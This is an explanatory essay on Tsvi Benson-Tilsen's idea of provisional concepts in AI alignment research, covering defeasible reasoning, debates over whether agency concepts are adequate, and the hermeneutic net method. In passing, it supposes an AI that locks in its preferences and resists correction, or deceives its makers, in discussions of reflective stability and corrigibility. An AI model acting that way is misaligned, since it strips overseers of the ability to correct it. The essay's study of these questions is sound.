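# Provisionality: Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on keeping concepts open to revision in alignment research

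## What the essay says and why it was written

In the short essay *Provisionality*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that many parts of a mind, including its concepts, are unfinished, and that the mind should treat them as things it may later need to change. Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician then working on the alignment of artificial intelligence (AI), completed the essay on 7 March 2023. He posted it on his blog and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites where alignment researchers publish much of their informal work. He thanks Sam Eisenstat, another alignment researcher, "for the basic notion of provisionality".

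### The field and the author

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people would want them to do. Benson-Tilsen is concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think about as wide a range of things as a human can, and perhaps do it better. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, a later post for newcomers, he calls the technical problem "pre-paradigm", meaning that nobody is close to knowing how to find a solution. The more usual word, "pre-paradigmatic", describes a field that has no shared concepts, methods or standards for what counts as a solution. People in such a field cannot choose from a list of well-posed problems, because they do not agree on what the problems are.

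In the comments under that post, he compares the task to reaching the Moon with the technology of ancient Greece. He likens most of what passes for alignment research to drawing nicer sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. The mathematical study of agents (systems that pursue goals) is, in his view, more like the early mathematics that eventually led to calculus, which rocket engineers would need much later. He thinks researchers have barely begun on questions as basic as what values are.

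Other researchers dispute this picture. In *We are confused about agency*, Cole Wyeth (2026), who works on the theory of agents, objected to a slogan common among his colleagues. He wrote that statistics, decision theory, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts for describing agents, and he found it hard to call that state of knowledge pre-paradigmatic. He gave about 65% probability to the stronger claim that "confused" is the wrong description. He compared agency to biological life, which has a few general principles and many particular mechanisms. Benson-Tilsen replied by asking whether a biologist who had never heard of Darwinian evolution wouldn't be missing fundamental concepts. Wyeth did agree in the same thread that the concepts needed for alignment in particular are missing, and applying the essay to alignment research requires only that narrower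 claim.

The field has not settled since. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the startup Timaeus had founded a nonprofit, Sequent, because "alignment is not on track". This complaint about progress leaves open whether poor concepts are the cause.

Benson-Tilsen did formal work before he turned to informal concepts. According to the Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen* page, he earned a degree in mathematics at the University of Chicago, went on leave from a doctorate in logic at Berkeley, and joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, in June 2017. There he worked on the foundations of rational agency, including logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted) and how an agent could make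 decisions by rules it would still endorse after reflecting on them.

Benson-Tilsen says he spent about a decade on the hard problem of alignment. Mother Jones (2026) reported that after seven years at MIRI he concluded he was not smart enough to solve it, and that he doubts anyone now is. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which argues for editing the genes of human embryos, in the hope that more intelligent people might succeed where his generation has not. In February 2026 he wrote under Wyeth's post that he had "moved out of AGI alignment research". His departure is weak evidence about the essay either way, because someone can handle concepts well and still fail at a problem that is too hard.

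### A glossary for growing minds

The essay is terse and consists mostly of definitions and lists. It defines a set of terms and lists a dozen or so one-line suggestions for handling unfinished elements, reasons why an element might be unfinished, and a few possible exceptions. It contains little continuous argument, and several entries depend on vocabulary from Benson-Tilsen's other posts.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't say in the essay why he wrote it, but those posts suggest a reason. The blog's archive page, *Showing posts from 2023* (2023), includes a piece from the same months called "The voyage of novelty". In it, he writes that people want AGI so that it will understand things nobody yet understands. Such a system must take in ideas that correspond to nothing already in it, and nobody knows how this novelty bears on what controls the mind. If a mind keeps acquiring such ideas, its older parts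 may come to mean or do something different. Anyone who hopes to shape the mind in advance then needs a way to talk about parts that will change. The most natural reading of the two pieces together is that "provisional" is his word for such parts.

He calls these parts mental elements, a deliberately loose term for anything in a mind that has some function there, such as a concept, a belief, a skill or a goal. In an earlier essay, *Structure, creativity, and novelty*, he warns that "element" is "not really a type", and he counts both propositions and "doing task X" as elements. A statement about elements in general may therefore make no sense for some of them. The looseness lets him discuss beliefs and habits together, but it also means that "revision" has to cover very different events, such as coming to doubt a belief and changing a skill through practice.

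Benson-Tilsen calls an element E provisional when "it is suitable to treat E as open to revision". The word "suitable" makes provisionality a claim about how a mind *ought* to treat an element, and he separates this from two matters of fact that a reader could easily confuse with it.

Benson-Tilsen distinguishes whether a mind should treat an element as open to revision from whether it actually does. He calls the actual treatment "as-if-provisional" when the mind does treat the element as open to revision. An element can be provisional without being treated that way, and it can be treated that way without being provisional. For example, a physicist in 1890 might assume without a second thought that two distant events either happen at the same moment or do not, whoever is watching. Her concept of simultaneity was provisional, because it needed rethinking, but she did not treat it as such.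 A student who works out seven times eight afresh each time he needs it, in case the answer has changed, is treating as provisional something he ought to treat as final.

Whether a concept is provisional also doesn't depend on whether anyone ever revises it. The physicist's concept would have been provisional even if she had died in 1900 without changing it. Benson-Tilsen describes a revision as a "witness" to earlier provisionality, meaning that if someone did revise an element, they probably should have been ready to. The "probably" is needed because people also change their concepts for bad reasons. A student who starts confusing speed with acceleration has revised a concept, but that doesn't mean he should have been expecting to revise it.

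The definition is unclear because it depends on what is suitable, and the essay gives no standard of suitability. Two people could agree on every fact about a concept and still disagree about whether it is provisional, if they wanted it for different purposes. For example, an engineer designing a bridge and a physicist studying gravity could reasonably disagree about whether Newton's idea of force is provisional.

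### Open and essentially provisional elements

Benson-Tilsen describes one kind of provisionality, which he calls openness. An element is open when a mind ought to treat it as able to gain relations to more elements. Every open element is provisional, since gaining a relation is a kind of revision. But not every provisional element is open, because some revisions add few or no relations. He illustrates this with the difference between updating a probability and deducing a consequence.

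Suppose a car will not start, and its owner thinks there is a 70% chance that the battery is flat and a 30% chance that the starter motor is broken. She already knows that dim headlights point to the battery, so she tries them, and they are dim. If dim headlights are about 3.9 times as likely with a flat battery as with a broken starter, the odds move from 7:3 to about 9:1, and her probabilities become 90% and 10%. Her probabilities have changed substantially, but she is still considering the same two hypotheses, each connected to the same things as before, and her idea of what dim headlights would mean is the same. The example therefore shows that her beliefs were provisional, but not that they were open.

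Next she reasons that if the battery is flat, a jump start from a neighbour's car should get the engine running. This deduction need not change her figures, but it connects the battery hypothesis to the neighbour's car, which had no bearing on it a minute earlier and can now provide evidence. Benson-Tilsen counts this kind of deduction as a sign of openness for that reason.

Or she remembers that modern cars have an immobiliser, a device that blocks the engine if it fails to recognise the key. She now has a third hypothesis, and has to move some probability to it from the first two. Evidence against both the battery and the starter no longer looks like a contradiction, because it now points to the immobiliser. She could not have reached this hypothesis by shifting probability between the first two; she had to think of it. Adding a hypothesis is the more important kind of change for research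 on minds, if Benson-Tilsen is right that the field lacks ideas more than it misjudges the odds of the ideas it already has.

The remaining term, "essentially provisional", is the strongest. It describes an element that is provisional by nature, so that no amount of clarifying or correcting makes it final. To explain "essentially", Benson-Tilsen borrows a notion from mathematical logic. A theory is decidable if some mechanical procedure can determine, for any sentence in its language, whether the sentence follows from the axioms. Some undecidable theories become decidable when axioms are added. The elementary theory of groups, for instance, becomes decidable with one more axiom, that the order of combining two elements makes no difference. Elementary arithmetic stays undecidable whatever axioms one adds, as long as the result is consistent, so logicians call it *essentially* undecidable.

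The parallel with concepts is fairly close. Many concepts are provisional the way group theory is undecidable, in that they lack something and the right addition would fix this. An essentially provisional concept would still need to be kept open to revision after every improvement. But logicians can prove essential undecidability, whereas Benson-Tilsen offers considerations for essential provisionality and often hedges them. He suggests that every element may be essentially provisional to some degree, partly because there are always new contexts in which a mind might use it.

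### The comparison with defeasible reasoning

A LessWrong reader commented that the essay reminded them of defeasibility, and linked to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* entry. The comparison is a good test of the idea because philosophers and computer scientists have worked on defeasible reasoning for decades and made much of it precise.

Reasoning is defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but could be true even if the conclusion is false. Deductive logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion that already follows. Defeasible reasoning is not monotonic, so new information can undermine a conclusion. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, someone to whom a thing looks red may presume that there is something red in front of her. If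 she then learns that all the light in the room is red, she can no longer presume this.

John Pollock, who developed Chisholm's idea, distinguished two ways this can happen. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion, as when a trustworthy friend tells her that the thing is white. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in this case. The red light is an undercutting defeater because it gives her a reason to stop trusting how the thing looks, without giving her a reason to think it is some other colour.

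Provisionality resembles defeasibility in that an element can be provisional even if nobody ever revises it, just as a conclusion can be defeasible even if nothing ever defeats it. If the element is a belief reached by defeasible reasoning, giving it up is one of the revisions Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

In Chisholm's case, the person withdraws a conclusion but keeps her concepts. "Red" means the same to her before and after she learns about the lighting. If she instead began to wonder what it is for a thing to be red, and came to distinguish how a surface reflects light from how it looks to a particular eye, her concept would change. So would the meaning of every sentence in which she used it, including the premise and conclusion of her original argument. Provisionality covers this second kind of change, and it also covers skills and goals, which are not conclusions from anything.

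The line between defeating a claim and revising a concept is less sharp in the law. H. L. A. Hart, a philosopher of law, observed that an agreement can meet every part of the usual definition of a contract and a judge may still find, because of some special circumstance, that there is no contract. The claim that the concept applies is defeated, and the problem seems to lie partly in the definition. A judge can allow one exception without changing the definition, but after enough exceptions lawyers may well decide that the definition was wrong and revise the concept.

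The bigger gap is in the formal tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several worked-out logics for defeasible inference, but it covers only reasoning from what normally happens to what has happened or will happen. It leaves out abduction, or arriving at a new explanation, partly because the formal study of abduction is still "quite rudimentary". Abduction is how the car's owner came to think of the immobiliser, and Benson-Tilsen uses the same word for gaining an idea one lacked. A researcher cannot simply apply the existing logics to provisional concepts, because they deal well with withdrawing a conclusion but not with finding a replacement concept, which is the hard part of revising one.

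### From minds to research

The essay describes minds in general, human or artificial, and does not address alignment researchers in particular. Benson-Tilsen made the application to alignment research explicit six months later in *A hermeneutic net for agency* (2023), completed on 4 September. There he writes that "our concepts are inadequate for alignment" and proposes the hermeneutic net, a method of analysing all the concepts related to agency together. He also gives a standard for judging whether a concept is suitable, which the earlier essay lacks: a concept is good enough when people who think with it could build AGI aligned with what humans want.

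That later essay has a short passage headed "Provisionality", in which he claims that "concepts about agents are by default essentially provisional". An agent can grow and modify itself, so a concept that describes some aspect of it well has to leave room for that aspect to change. Concepts for simple physical systems, he says, can be more clean-cut. If he is right, even a researcher who had cleared up every present confusion about agents would have to keep the resulting concepts open to revision.

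## Judging which concepts should stay open to revision

Even if concepts about agents are open to revision by nature, a researcher who uses dozens of them has to decide which ones to worry about. *Provisionality* lists several reasons why a concept might need revising. For example, people may be uncertain about it, know it only from first encounters, or not yet have made all of it explicit. It may also conflict with something else they believe, or they may be about to use it in a new context.

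### Five questions, with examples from alignment

Uncertainty is the easiest to spot. People understand the options but don't know which is right, so evidence or argument could help them decide. In the comments under *We are confused about agency*, one participant listed about twenty things and asked which were agents. The respondent said that a dog, Amazon and the AI model Claude are agents and that evolution is not, but had no strong opinion about a thermostat. The respondent thinks of agents as a cluster of things that share properties such as learning and planning, and doubts that a sharp definition is possible or necessary, so on this view uncertainty about thermostats does little harm.

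A concept known only from first encounters has a deeper problem, because nobody has the right idea yet. Benson-Tilsen imagines someone who knows a shoelace only as one of the floppy things sticking out of a shoe. She can point at it, but she doesn't understand it until she learns that pulling one end outward pulls the other inward. Alignment researchers are in this position with "wanting". People recognise wanting in themselves and in animals, and they use a family of words for it (value, intention, goal, trying, motive), but they can't say what it would be in a mind unlike theirs. Defining agency doesn't help much. LessWrong's *Agency* page, for example, defines it as acting effectively to achieve one's goals, which presupposes an idea of what goals are.

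Benson-Tilsen calls labels of this sort First Names, and contrasts them with True Names. A First Name picks something out at first contact. "Gene" was one in 1909, when biologists adopted the word for whatever carried heredity, decades before anyone knew that this was DNA. The alignment researcher John Wentworth defined "True Name" for the field in *Why Agent Foundations?* as a mathematical formulation that still fits a concept when a powerful system optimises for it. Exam marks are not the True Name of learning, because a school that does everything it can to raise marks will soon raise them without teaching more. The leading candidate for the True Name of wanting is the utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a number for how desirable it is. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, Benson-Tilsen objects that it recovers only some of what people mean by wanting. First Names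 are still useful, because researchers can't look for the True Name of something they can't refer to.

The third question is about the parts of a concept that people rely on without stating. Benson-Tilsen's example is honesty. In a dialogue he made up, a researcher hopes to align an AI by making it honest, and settles on training a separate "reporter" that reads facts off the AI's internal workings. Benson-Tilsen suspects that honesty looked promising for a reason the researcher never stated, which is that an honest speaker reports from the same viewpoint that does the planning, so an honest AI would reveal all of its plans. The reporter has a different viewpoint and could miss any planning it did not recognise. Because the researcher hadn't made this intuition explicit, they couldn't see that the proposal had dropped it.

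The fourth sign is conflict. When two beliefs contradict each other, at least one has to go, and the same holds for choices that can be money-pumped. An agent is money-pumped when someone offers it a series of trades that it accepts one by one, leaving it where it started but with less money. Many alignment researchers have concluded that any system nobody can money-pump must be maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of its utility function. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth described trying to apply this idea to financial markets. Nobody can pump money out of an ideal market, so it should have a utility function. He then came across a result from economics that even ideal markets need not have a "representative agent", a single agent whose preferences would account for what the market does.

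For example, Ann and Ben own a piece of fruit together and trade only if both agree. Ann much prefers apples and Ben much prefers pears. If they hold a pear, Ben will refuse to swap it for an apple and a penny. If they hold an apple, Ann will refuse to swap it for a pear and a penny. If Ann and Ben together had a utility function *u* and always took the better option, the first refusal would mean that *u*(pear) ≥ *u*(apple + penny) > *u*(apple), and the second that *u*(apple) ≥ *u*(pear + penny) > *u*(pear). These can't both be true, so together they have no utility function. Yet nobody can money-pump them, because neither agrees to a trade that leaves him or her worse off.

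Researchers have to revise something, but it may not be the concept of an agent. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that any theorem establishes what the lesson requires. If that is right, researchers should drop a mistaken belief about the mathematics and can keep the concept.

The last question is whether a concept will be used in a context it doesn't yet suit. "Error" is an example. Someone who corrects a sum relies on a fixed standard for the right answer. Benson-Tilsen wants a corrigible AI to believe that it may be flawed at any level, including in its standards and in its procedures for correcting flaws. The ordinary concept of error gives little guidance about what counts as a mistake when the standard itself is in doubt. He says that descriptions of corrigibility push such words "to their limits or beyond".

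For nearly every important concept in alignment, the answer to at least one of these questions is yes, so we can't use them to sort concepts into safe and unsafe. They are more useful for predicting what kind of revision to expect. For example, a better argument might settle whether a thermostat is an agent, but working out what wanting is will probably take an idea that nobody has had yet.

### When the thing to be understood keeps growing

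In all these cases a researcher could hope to reach a full understanding eventually, because the thing being studied stays fixed and the mind's understanding can get closer and closer to complete. Benson-Tilsen is more interested in things that become more complex as the mind understands more. He calls them noncartesian, after Descartes's picture of a mind that stands apart from the world it thinks about. He argues that if something must, by its nature, grow along with the mind, the mind's understanding of it is essentially provisional.

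Benson-Tilsen refers readers to embedded agency. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts real agents with "dualistic" ones such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI does reasonably well in any environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI, so it can't be part of any such environment. It also doesn't need to reason about itself. A real agent is part of the world it is trying to understand, and some of what it studies changes when it learns.

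Benson-Tilsen's first case is truth. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true," is true exactly when it is not true. He gives the example without explanation, but the logician Alfred Tarski's well-known remedy probably shows what he means. Tarski defined truth for one language within a richer one, so the first language can't express its own liar sentence. Defining truth for the richer language then takes a still richer language. On this account, each time a mind works out what truth is for everything it can say, it becomes able to say more. But other logicians keep a single concept of truth and weaken the rules of logic instead, so the example depends on accepting Tarski's remedy.

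The notion of set is a stronger case. Mathematicians picture the universe of sets as built up in levels, each containing sets of things from lower levels. Benson-Tilsen quotes the philosopher Penelope Maddy on a rule of thumb called reflection, according to which this universe is "so complex that it cannot be completely described". By this rule, any statement true of the whole universe is already true of some level within it, so no such statement can single out the universe. Some mathematicians use this reasoning to argue for inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from below by the usual ways of building sets. The universe can't be reached this way, so some level within it should be unreachable too. Mathematicians who accept reflection, unlike those who reject it, have therefore agreed in advance that every description of the universe of sets is incomplete.

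The third case, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, is a mind's understanding of itself. This understanding is provisional because the mind uses it and changes as a result. For example, a man who realises that he always sides with the last person he spoke to may start to correct for it, which makes his description of himself out of date. Self-reference alone doesn't make self-understanding provisional. A computer program can contain and print its own full text, so a complete self-description doesn't require an endless series of descriptions within descriptions.

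Wyeth made a similar observation in the comments under his post on confusion about agency. He wrote that agents invent theory, so a theory of agents "keeps pulling more stuff into itself". Benson-Tilsen agreed. But Wyeth doubts that the process has an end, or that anyone needs to reach it to make AI safe.

### The argument from changing agents

Written out in full, Benson-Tilsen's argument that concepts about agents are essentially provisional has four steps:

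1. Any aspect of an agent might change.
2. A concept that describes some aspect of an agent well must be able to relate to whatever that aspect becomes.
3. Gaining such relations is a way of being revised.
4. Agents are changeable by nature, so the need for revision never ends.

He adds that a part of the mind can take on a new meaning even if the part itself stays the same. A piece of code behaves differently when someone rewrites a function it calls. Similarly, an agent that keeps its goal but changes its decision theory (its rules for choosing actions) may pursue that goal very differently.

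The second step is the weak one. A thing can change while a description of it stays true. The water in a river is always changing, but nobody has to revise the concept of a river because of that. Benson-Tilsen gave better counterexamples himself in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (tsvibt, 2023), four days after he finished the first essay. He noted that an observer can "comprehend" an element that is still provisional, which means knowing it well enough that some conclusions hold in a very wide range of future situations. For example, Garry Kasparov's view of a chess position is provisional because he keeps having new ideas about it, but an observer who could not predict a single move can still guess that he will win.

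A Bayesian, who revises beliefs by the rules of probability, is a more exact example. Its beliefs keep changing, but an observer can prove theorems about how they change. With some caveats, one of which is that it must start with a rich enough range of hypotheses, it will probably end up with correct beliefs. Even an observer who has no idea what it will come to think about a proposition P can expect its probabilities to satisfy

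p(P) ≈ 1 − p(¬P),

where ¬P means "not P". If it gives P a probability of 0.7 today, it gives ¬P about 0.3. If new evidence moves P to 0.95 tomorrow, ¬P will be at about 0.05. Both beliefs have changed and the relation between them hasn't.

Benson-Tilsen anticipates the reply that researchers should look for more relations like this. He says these relations are also provisional, because many parts of a mind affect whether their conditions hold. The equation describes a mind only while the mind thinks in terms of P and keeps its probabilities consistent. He is more worried about whatever part of a mind directs its efforts towards what it wants. Any process in the mind that is trying to achieve something has a reason to interfere with that part, and if one succeeds, an observer's account of what the mind wants becomes wrong.

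This answer supports a weaker claim than he needs. If a mind changes itself, we might have to revise our belief that it has consistent probabilities, but it would still be true that any mind with consistent probabilities satisfies the equation. So the argument gives a researcher good reason to keep checking whether a concept still applies to a changing agent, and a weaker reason to expect the concept itself to change. The first reason may be enough for an engineer, because even an accurate concept is little help in controlling a system it no longer describes.

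### What might not be provisional

Benson-Tilsen tentatively suggests a few concepts that are not provisional, including True Names, "if such exist", and the terms of the untyped lambda calculus, a tiny formal language for functions, with rules that leave nothing to interpret. He also says that scientific progress makes some ideas less provisional by widening the range of conditions under which they accurately describe the world.

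The candidate that matters most for alignment is reflective stability, which means surviving a mind's own efforts to improve itself. If a mind deliberately keeps a preference fixed, it is appropriate to treat that preference as fixed. In the 2026 discussion, Benson-Tilsen said that he is keen to change himself radically in the long run, but thinks he could decide now never to torture a person pointlessly and, left to himself, would never change his mind. He admits that this is only a feeling he can't fully justify. Reflective stability also fits awkwardly with corrigibility, which he thinks implies being provisional. A system that locks in its preferences is easier to predict, but it may resist correction if those preferences are wrong.

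### Whether agency needs new concepts

A concept can be open to revision and still be good enough to work with. Much of the dispute under Wyeth's post of 17 February 2026 is about whether existing concepts of agency are good enough. Wyeth, who doubts that "confused" is the right word, wanted researchers to name narrower confusions that bear on safety. One is what it would mean for a powerful learning system to store its knowledge in a form people can read. Another is what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He sees the first as a question about people's trust in an AI and the second as a question about the AI's trust in people.

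Richard Ngo, another researcher who writes about agency, replied that Wyeth had misdescribed the opposing view. He said the field does have a paradigm, expected utility maximisation, with enough anomalies to suggest that a much better one can be found. He gave the example of physicists before Einstein, who had many accurate equations that used space and time but were still confused about both. He concluded that researchers should pursue the clearest anomalies, whether or not these look relevant to safety.

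Wyeth answered that expected utility works quite well for ideal agents. For bounded agents, which have limited time and memory, he sees no reason to expect one elegant theory, and thinks different models may suit different aspects of them. He also considers AI safety an engineering problem, more like landing on the Moon than discovering relativity. Ngo conceded that his account of progress depends on a clean theory of bounded agents existing. Another commenter argued that such a theory should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits are removed. Wyeth correctly pointed out that even if the theory would have this property, that doesn't show the theory exists.

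Wentworth's markets somewhat support Ngo's view, because even an *ideal* market has no utility function, so limited time and memory can't be the whole explanation. But a market is a group, and researchers may already have an alternative concept for groups that accounts for the anomaly. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* listed several accounts of agency that do without utility maximisation, including "coalitional agency".

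Wyeth had suggested that biology's confused period was short, because the field lacked unifying principles only until Lamarck, whom he called a contemporary of Darwin. (Lamarck in fact published his theory in 1809, the year Darwin was born and fifty years before *On the Origin of Species*.) Benson-Tilsen replied with the earlier example of Linnaeus, who classified living things in the eighteenth century. A biologist of the next generation could have said that the field now had a conceptual scheme and was no longer confused. Linnaeus's work was a great advance, but she would have been wrong to assume that no later insight would make her own concepts look poor. Biologists in 1900 knew nothing of the networks by which genes switch one another on and off, and Benson-Tilsen guesses that biologists in 2026 have similar gaps.

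The analogy shows that feeling well supplied with concepts is poor evidence that you are. But it applies equally to any science at any time, so it can't show that our concepts of agency are worse than our concepts in chemistry. Both men base their views on that question on their own reading. Benson-Tilsen says he searched several fields and mostly didn't find what he was looking for, while Wyeth says the existing work looks better the more he studies it.

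Their most useful disagreement is about what to study. Wyeth thinks it's a mistake to study what a mind is when the goal is to understand trust. He adds that designing one system that works predictably is often easier than understanding an arbitrary one, just as programmers can write programs they can verify but can't verify every program. Benson-Tilsen replies that a researcher who doesn't know which parts of a mind survive self-modification can't tell whether the part she is studying will last. But he expects some parts to stabilize over time and would build the core theory of agency around those, which makes his position more moderate than the argument from changing agents suggests.

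A commenter on *A hermeneutic net for agency* proposed taking as given the many concepts on Benson-Tilsen's list that already belong to established fields, such as probability, cause and information. Researchers would focus their philosophical work on intelligence, agency and ethics, and define these using the established concepts rather than one another. They would then build AI agents that follow a proposed theory and test them, first in simulated worlds like those of Minecraft or The Sims and later in restricted real settings. The commenter acknowledged that the established theories are probably not final, but thought that questioning them was unlikely to be useful.

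Benson-Tilsen's own examples are a reason for caution about this division, since the concepts of truth and set come from logic and mathematics, two of the most established fields. Yet mathematicians prove theorems about sets without waiting for the notion to be final, which supports the commenter. Work in other established fields may also be relevant. *Agents without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, draws on anthropology and sociology to contest the common assumption in AI research that agency is purely a property of an individual.

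The proposed simulations would show when a theory predicts the wrong behaviour in a small world, which is a harder test than most ideas about agency have faced. They would be less informative about the changes that worry Benson-Tilsen, because an agent might behave as predicted in the simulation and then stop fitting the theory once it learned things the simulation didn't contain.

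## Working with a concept that is expected to change

A researcher who expects to revise a concept still has to use it in the meantime. *Provisionality* lists suggestions for doing this, most of them one line long. They amount to relying on the concept less, checking it whenever something new turns up, and looking for a better version.

### Relying less, checking and searching

Benson-Tilsen advises people not to rely on a provisional concept staying the same or serving only one purpose, and to expect others to have different versions of it. For example, one researcher may use "goal" for what designers trained a system to achieve, and another for what the system actually pursues. They could agree that a system has a harmless goal and still make opposite predictions about what it will do.

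He also suggests planning for the concept to improve, perhaps by becoming more accurate or more widely applicable. Programmers do something like this when they write polymorphic code, which works on many types of data. A routine that can sort anything with an order will sort dates next year, even if the programmer has only numbers to sort today. But the programmer has to guess what future data will have in common with present data, and the routine can't sort data that has no order.

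When a mind learns something new, it should check whether its older concepts have to change and whether they now can. Anatomists who found that whales breathe with lungs and suckle their young had to stop counting them as fish. DNA sequencing didn't contradict what biologists thought about bacteria in that way, but it let them tell apart species that look identical under a microscope. Benson-Tilsen expects the most trouble from what he calls diasystemic novelty, which is spread through many parts of a mind rather than added as a separate part. One of his examples is a sound shift in a language. When speakers begin to pronounce a consonant differently, they change every word that contains it, whereas adding a new word leaves the others unchanged.

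The remaining suggestions are ways to look for revisions before anything forces them. One is to find and unify "conceptual Doppelgängers", which are concepts that do the same job in a mind that hasn't connected them. Ancient astronomers did this when they realised that the morning star and the evening star were the same object. Another is to reconstruct everything a concept does using other concepts. People on Earth use "heavy" both for things that are hard to lift and for things that are hard to get moving. On the Moon, one word no longer fits both, because a loaded trolley is much easier to lift there but still hard to get moving. The concepts of mass and gravity together cover both uses, and they also work on the Moon.

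Benson-Tilsen doesn't rank these suggestions or estimate how much effort they take. Checking a concept when something new turns up takes effort only then, but someone could keep looking for improvements forever.

### How mathematicians revised the function

Benson-Tilsen refers readers to the historian A. P. Youschkevitch's account of the mathematical function, a concept that survived repeated revision. Mathematicians took a long time to reach today's definition, in which a function is any correspondence that assigns exactly one output to each input, whether or not anyone can write down a rule for it.

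According to MacTutor's *The function concept*, Leonhard Euler put functions at the centre of mathematical analysis in 1748. He defined a function as an "analytic expression", roughly a formula, made from a variable and constants. He called a function continuous if a single formula gave all its values, and mixed if it needed different formulas in different places.

A problem in physics soon raised difficulties for this definition. Jean d'Alembert had worked out how a stretched string vibrates if a single formula describes its starting shape. Euler objected in 1749 that real strings can start in other shapes. In a 1755 book, he gave a much wider definition, under which one quantity is a function of another if it depends on the other in any way. He went back to using functions with formulas for the rest of the book.

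Euler's division into continuous and mixed functions also broke down, because he had classified the ways functions are written and mistaken this for a classification of the functions themselves. Augustin-Louis Cauchy showed this most clearly in 1844 with the function that equals *x* when *x* is zero or more, and −*x* when *x* is negative. It has two formulas, so it is mixed. But the single formula √(*x*²) gives the same values, so the function is also continuous. At *x* = −3, for instance, −*x* is 3 and √9 is also 3.

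By then Joseph Fourier, who studied the flow of heat, had raised a more serious objection by showing that a series of sines and cosines can represent some functions whose values jump. Euler would not have expected this of a single expression. In 1822 Fourier defined a function as a succession of arbitrary values that need not follow any common law, but his proofs assumed functions without jumps.

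Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet proved in 1829 that Fourier's series converges (settles on a definite value) for functions with only finitely many jumps, peaks and troughs. In the same paper he described a function that takes one value at every rational number and another at every irrational number, so it jumps everywhere and can't be drawn. Many writers credit him with the modern definition of a function, but historians disagree about this, and Maloney's *Pathological Functions in the 18th and 19th Centuries* compares several of their accounts. Youschkevitch pointed out that Dirichlet's 1837 definition covers only continuous functions, in the modern sense, even though he worked with discontinuous ones. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that Dirichlet didn't regard his own strange example as a genuine function. Maloney finds Lakatos the most accurate, but notes that he missed the mismatch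 Youschkevitch had seen. Dirichlet apparently used a wider range of functions than his definition allowed, the opposite of what Fourier had done.

Benson-Tilsen argues that each revision kept much of the earlier concept's character. His example is composition, or applying one function to the result of another. Euler could compose two functions by substituting one formula into the other, but composition still works when there is no useful formula to substitute. For example, let *D*(*x*) be 1 when *x* is rational and 0 when it is irrational. This function is discontinuous everywhere, but *D*(*D*(*x*)) is 1 for every *x* because 0 and 1 are both rational.

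The example shows that people can revise a concept thoroughly without starting again. It is less helpful to someone in the middle of a revision, who has to guess which features will last. A mathematician in 1750 might reasonably have thought that a formula was more essential to a function than composition. Perhaps what people do with a thing is generally more likely to last than how they write it down, but one case can't establish that.

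Neighbouring concepts had to change too. "Continuous" came to describe how a function's values vary, regardless of the formulas used to define it. Dirichlet held that the integral of his strange function had no meaning, and Henri Lebesgue later widened the concept of an integral to give it one. All this took well over a century, and Benson-Tilsen thinks ordinary science is too slow to solve alignment.

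### Revising many concepts together

Benson-Tilsen proposes the hermeneutic net as a short cut. Hermeneutics is the study of interpretation, in which understanding a passage and understanding the whole text depend on each other. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, he conjectures that some improvements in how people think about minds require changing several concepts at once, because changing only one or two would make things worse. He compares this to a climbing move in which the climber lets go with most of her limbs and has to catch several new holds together.

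The method starts from a promising idea and a concept that the idea depends on. Benson-Tilsen's example is the idea of building a corrigible AI, which would believe that it may be flawed at any level, so "flaw" is a concept worth analysing. He does not work through the example, but his instructions make it fairly clear how an analysis could go.

The researcher begins by unpacking "flaw". She collects clear examples (a brake that sticks), clear non-examples (the missing roof of a convertible) and unclear cases. She also looks for the intuitions behind the word and for cases that fit one intuition but not another. A flaw might be a departure from what the maker intended, or a failure by the standards of the activity. Suppose a programmer wants a chess program that a six-year-old can beat, but a typo makes it play like a grandmaster. The program departs from its maker's intention but doesn't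 fail by the standards of chess.

Next she collects the demands on the concept, mostly from statements she wants it to make true. For the statement about corrigibility to be true, an AI must be able to regard its own standards as flawed. It can't easily do this if a flaw is whatever fails by those standards. Defining flaws by the maker's intention seems better, but makers can intend the wrong thing. If they want a system that keeps people on a website for as long as possible, and they get one, we would still want it to regard that goal as a possible flaw. At this stage she should also ask whether she needs the word at all, because people who analyse a concept may become biased towards keeping it, a point Benson-Tilsen credits to Mateusz Bagiński.

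The researcher then generates replacement concepts. Benson-Tilsen has no procedure for this ("Make concepts, somehow"), but he suggests describing the same thought repeatedly in different words, or compressing a long description into a single idea. A chess beginner compresses in this way when learning to see a series of threats to pawns as undermining a pawn chain. For "flaw", the researcher might try "any feature that the makers would remove if they understood its effects".

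Finally, she carries the change through to related concepts by restating the examples and demands in the new terms. Under the new definition, a corrigible AI believes that it has features its makers would remove if they understood them. This covers the website case. It also gives an AI that wants correction a reason not to deceive its makers, because deceived makers can't tell what to remove. But the new definition depends more on what "understand" means. If the AI knows far more than its makers, it may have to explain the effects to them, and the definition works only if explaining something differs from talking people into it. So "understand" and "deceive" now need analysis too.

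Benson-Tilsen calls this spread "infectious questioning". A researcher who starts with one concept soon doubts all of them and gives up. His remedy is to do enough preliminary work on every relevant concept that its examples, intuitions and known conflicts are ready for use in other inquiries. That is a lot of work, since he lists just over a hundred relevant words. These make more than 5,000 pairs, too many to recheck after every revision. He says relatively few of the connections are essential, which is plausible, but a researcher may have to follow a connection to find out whether it is essential.

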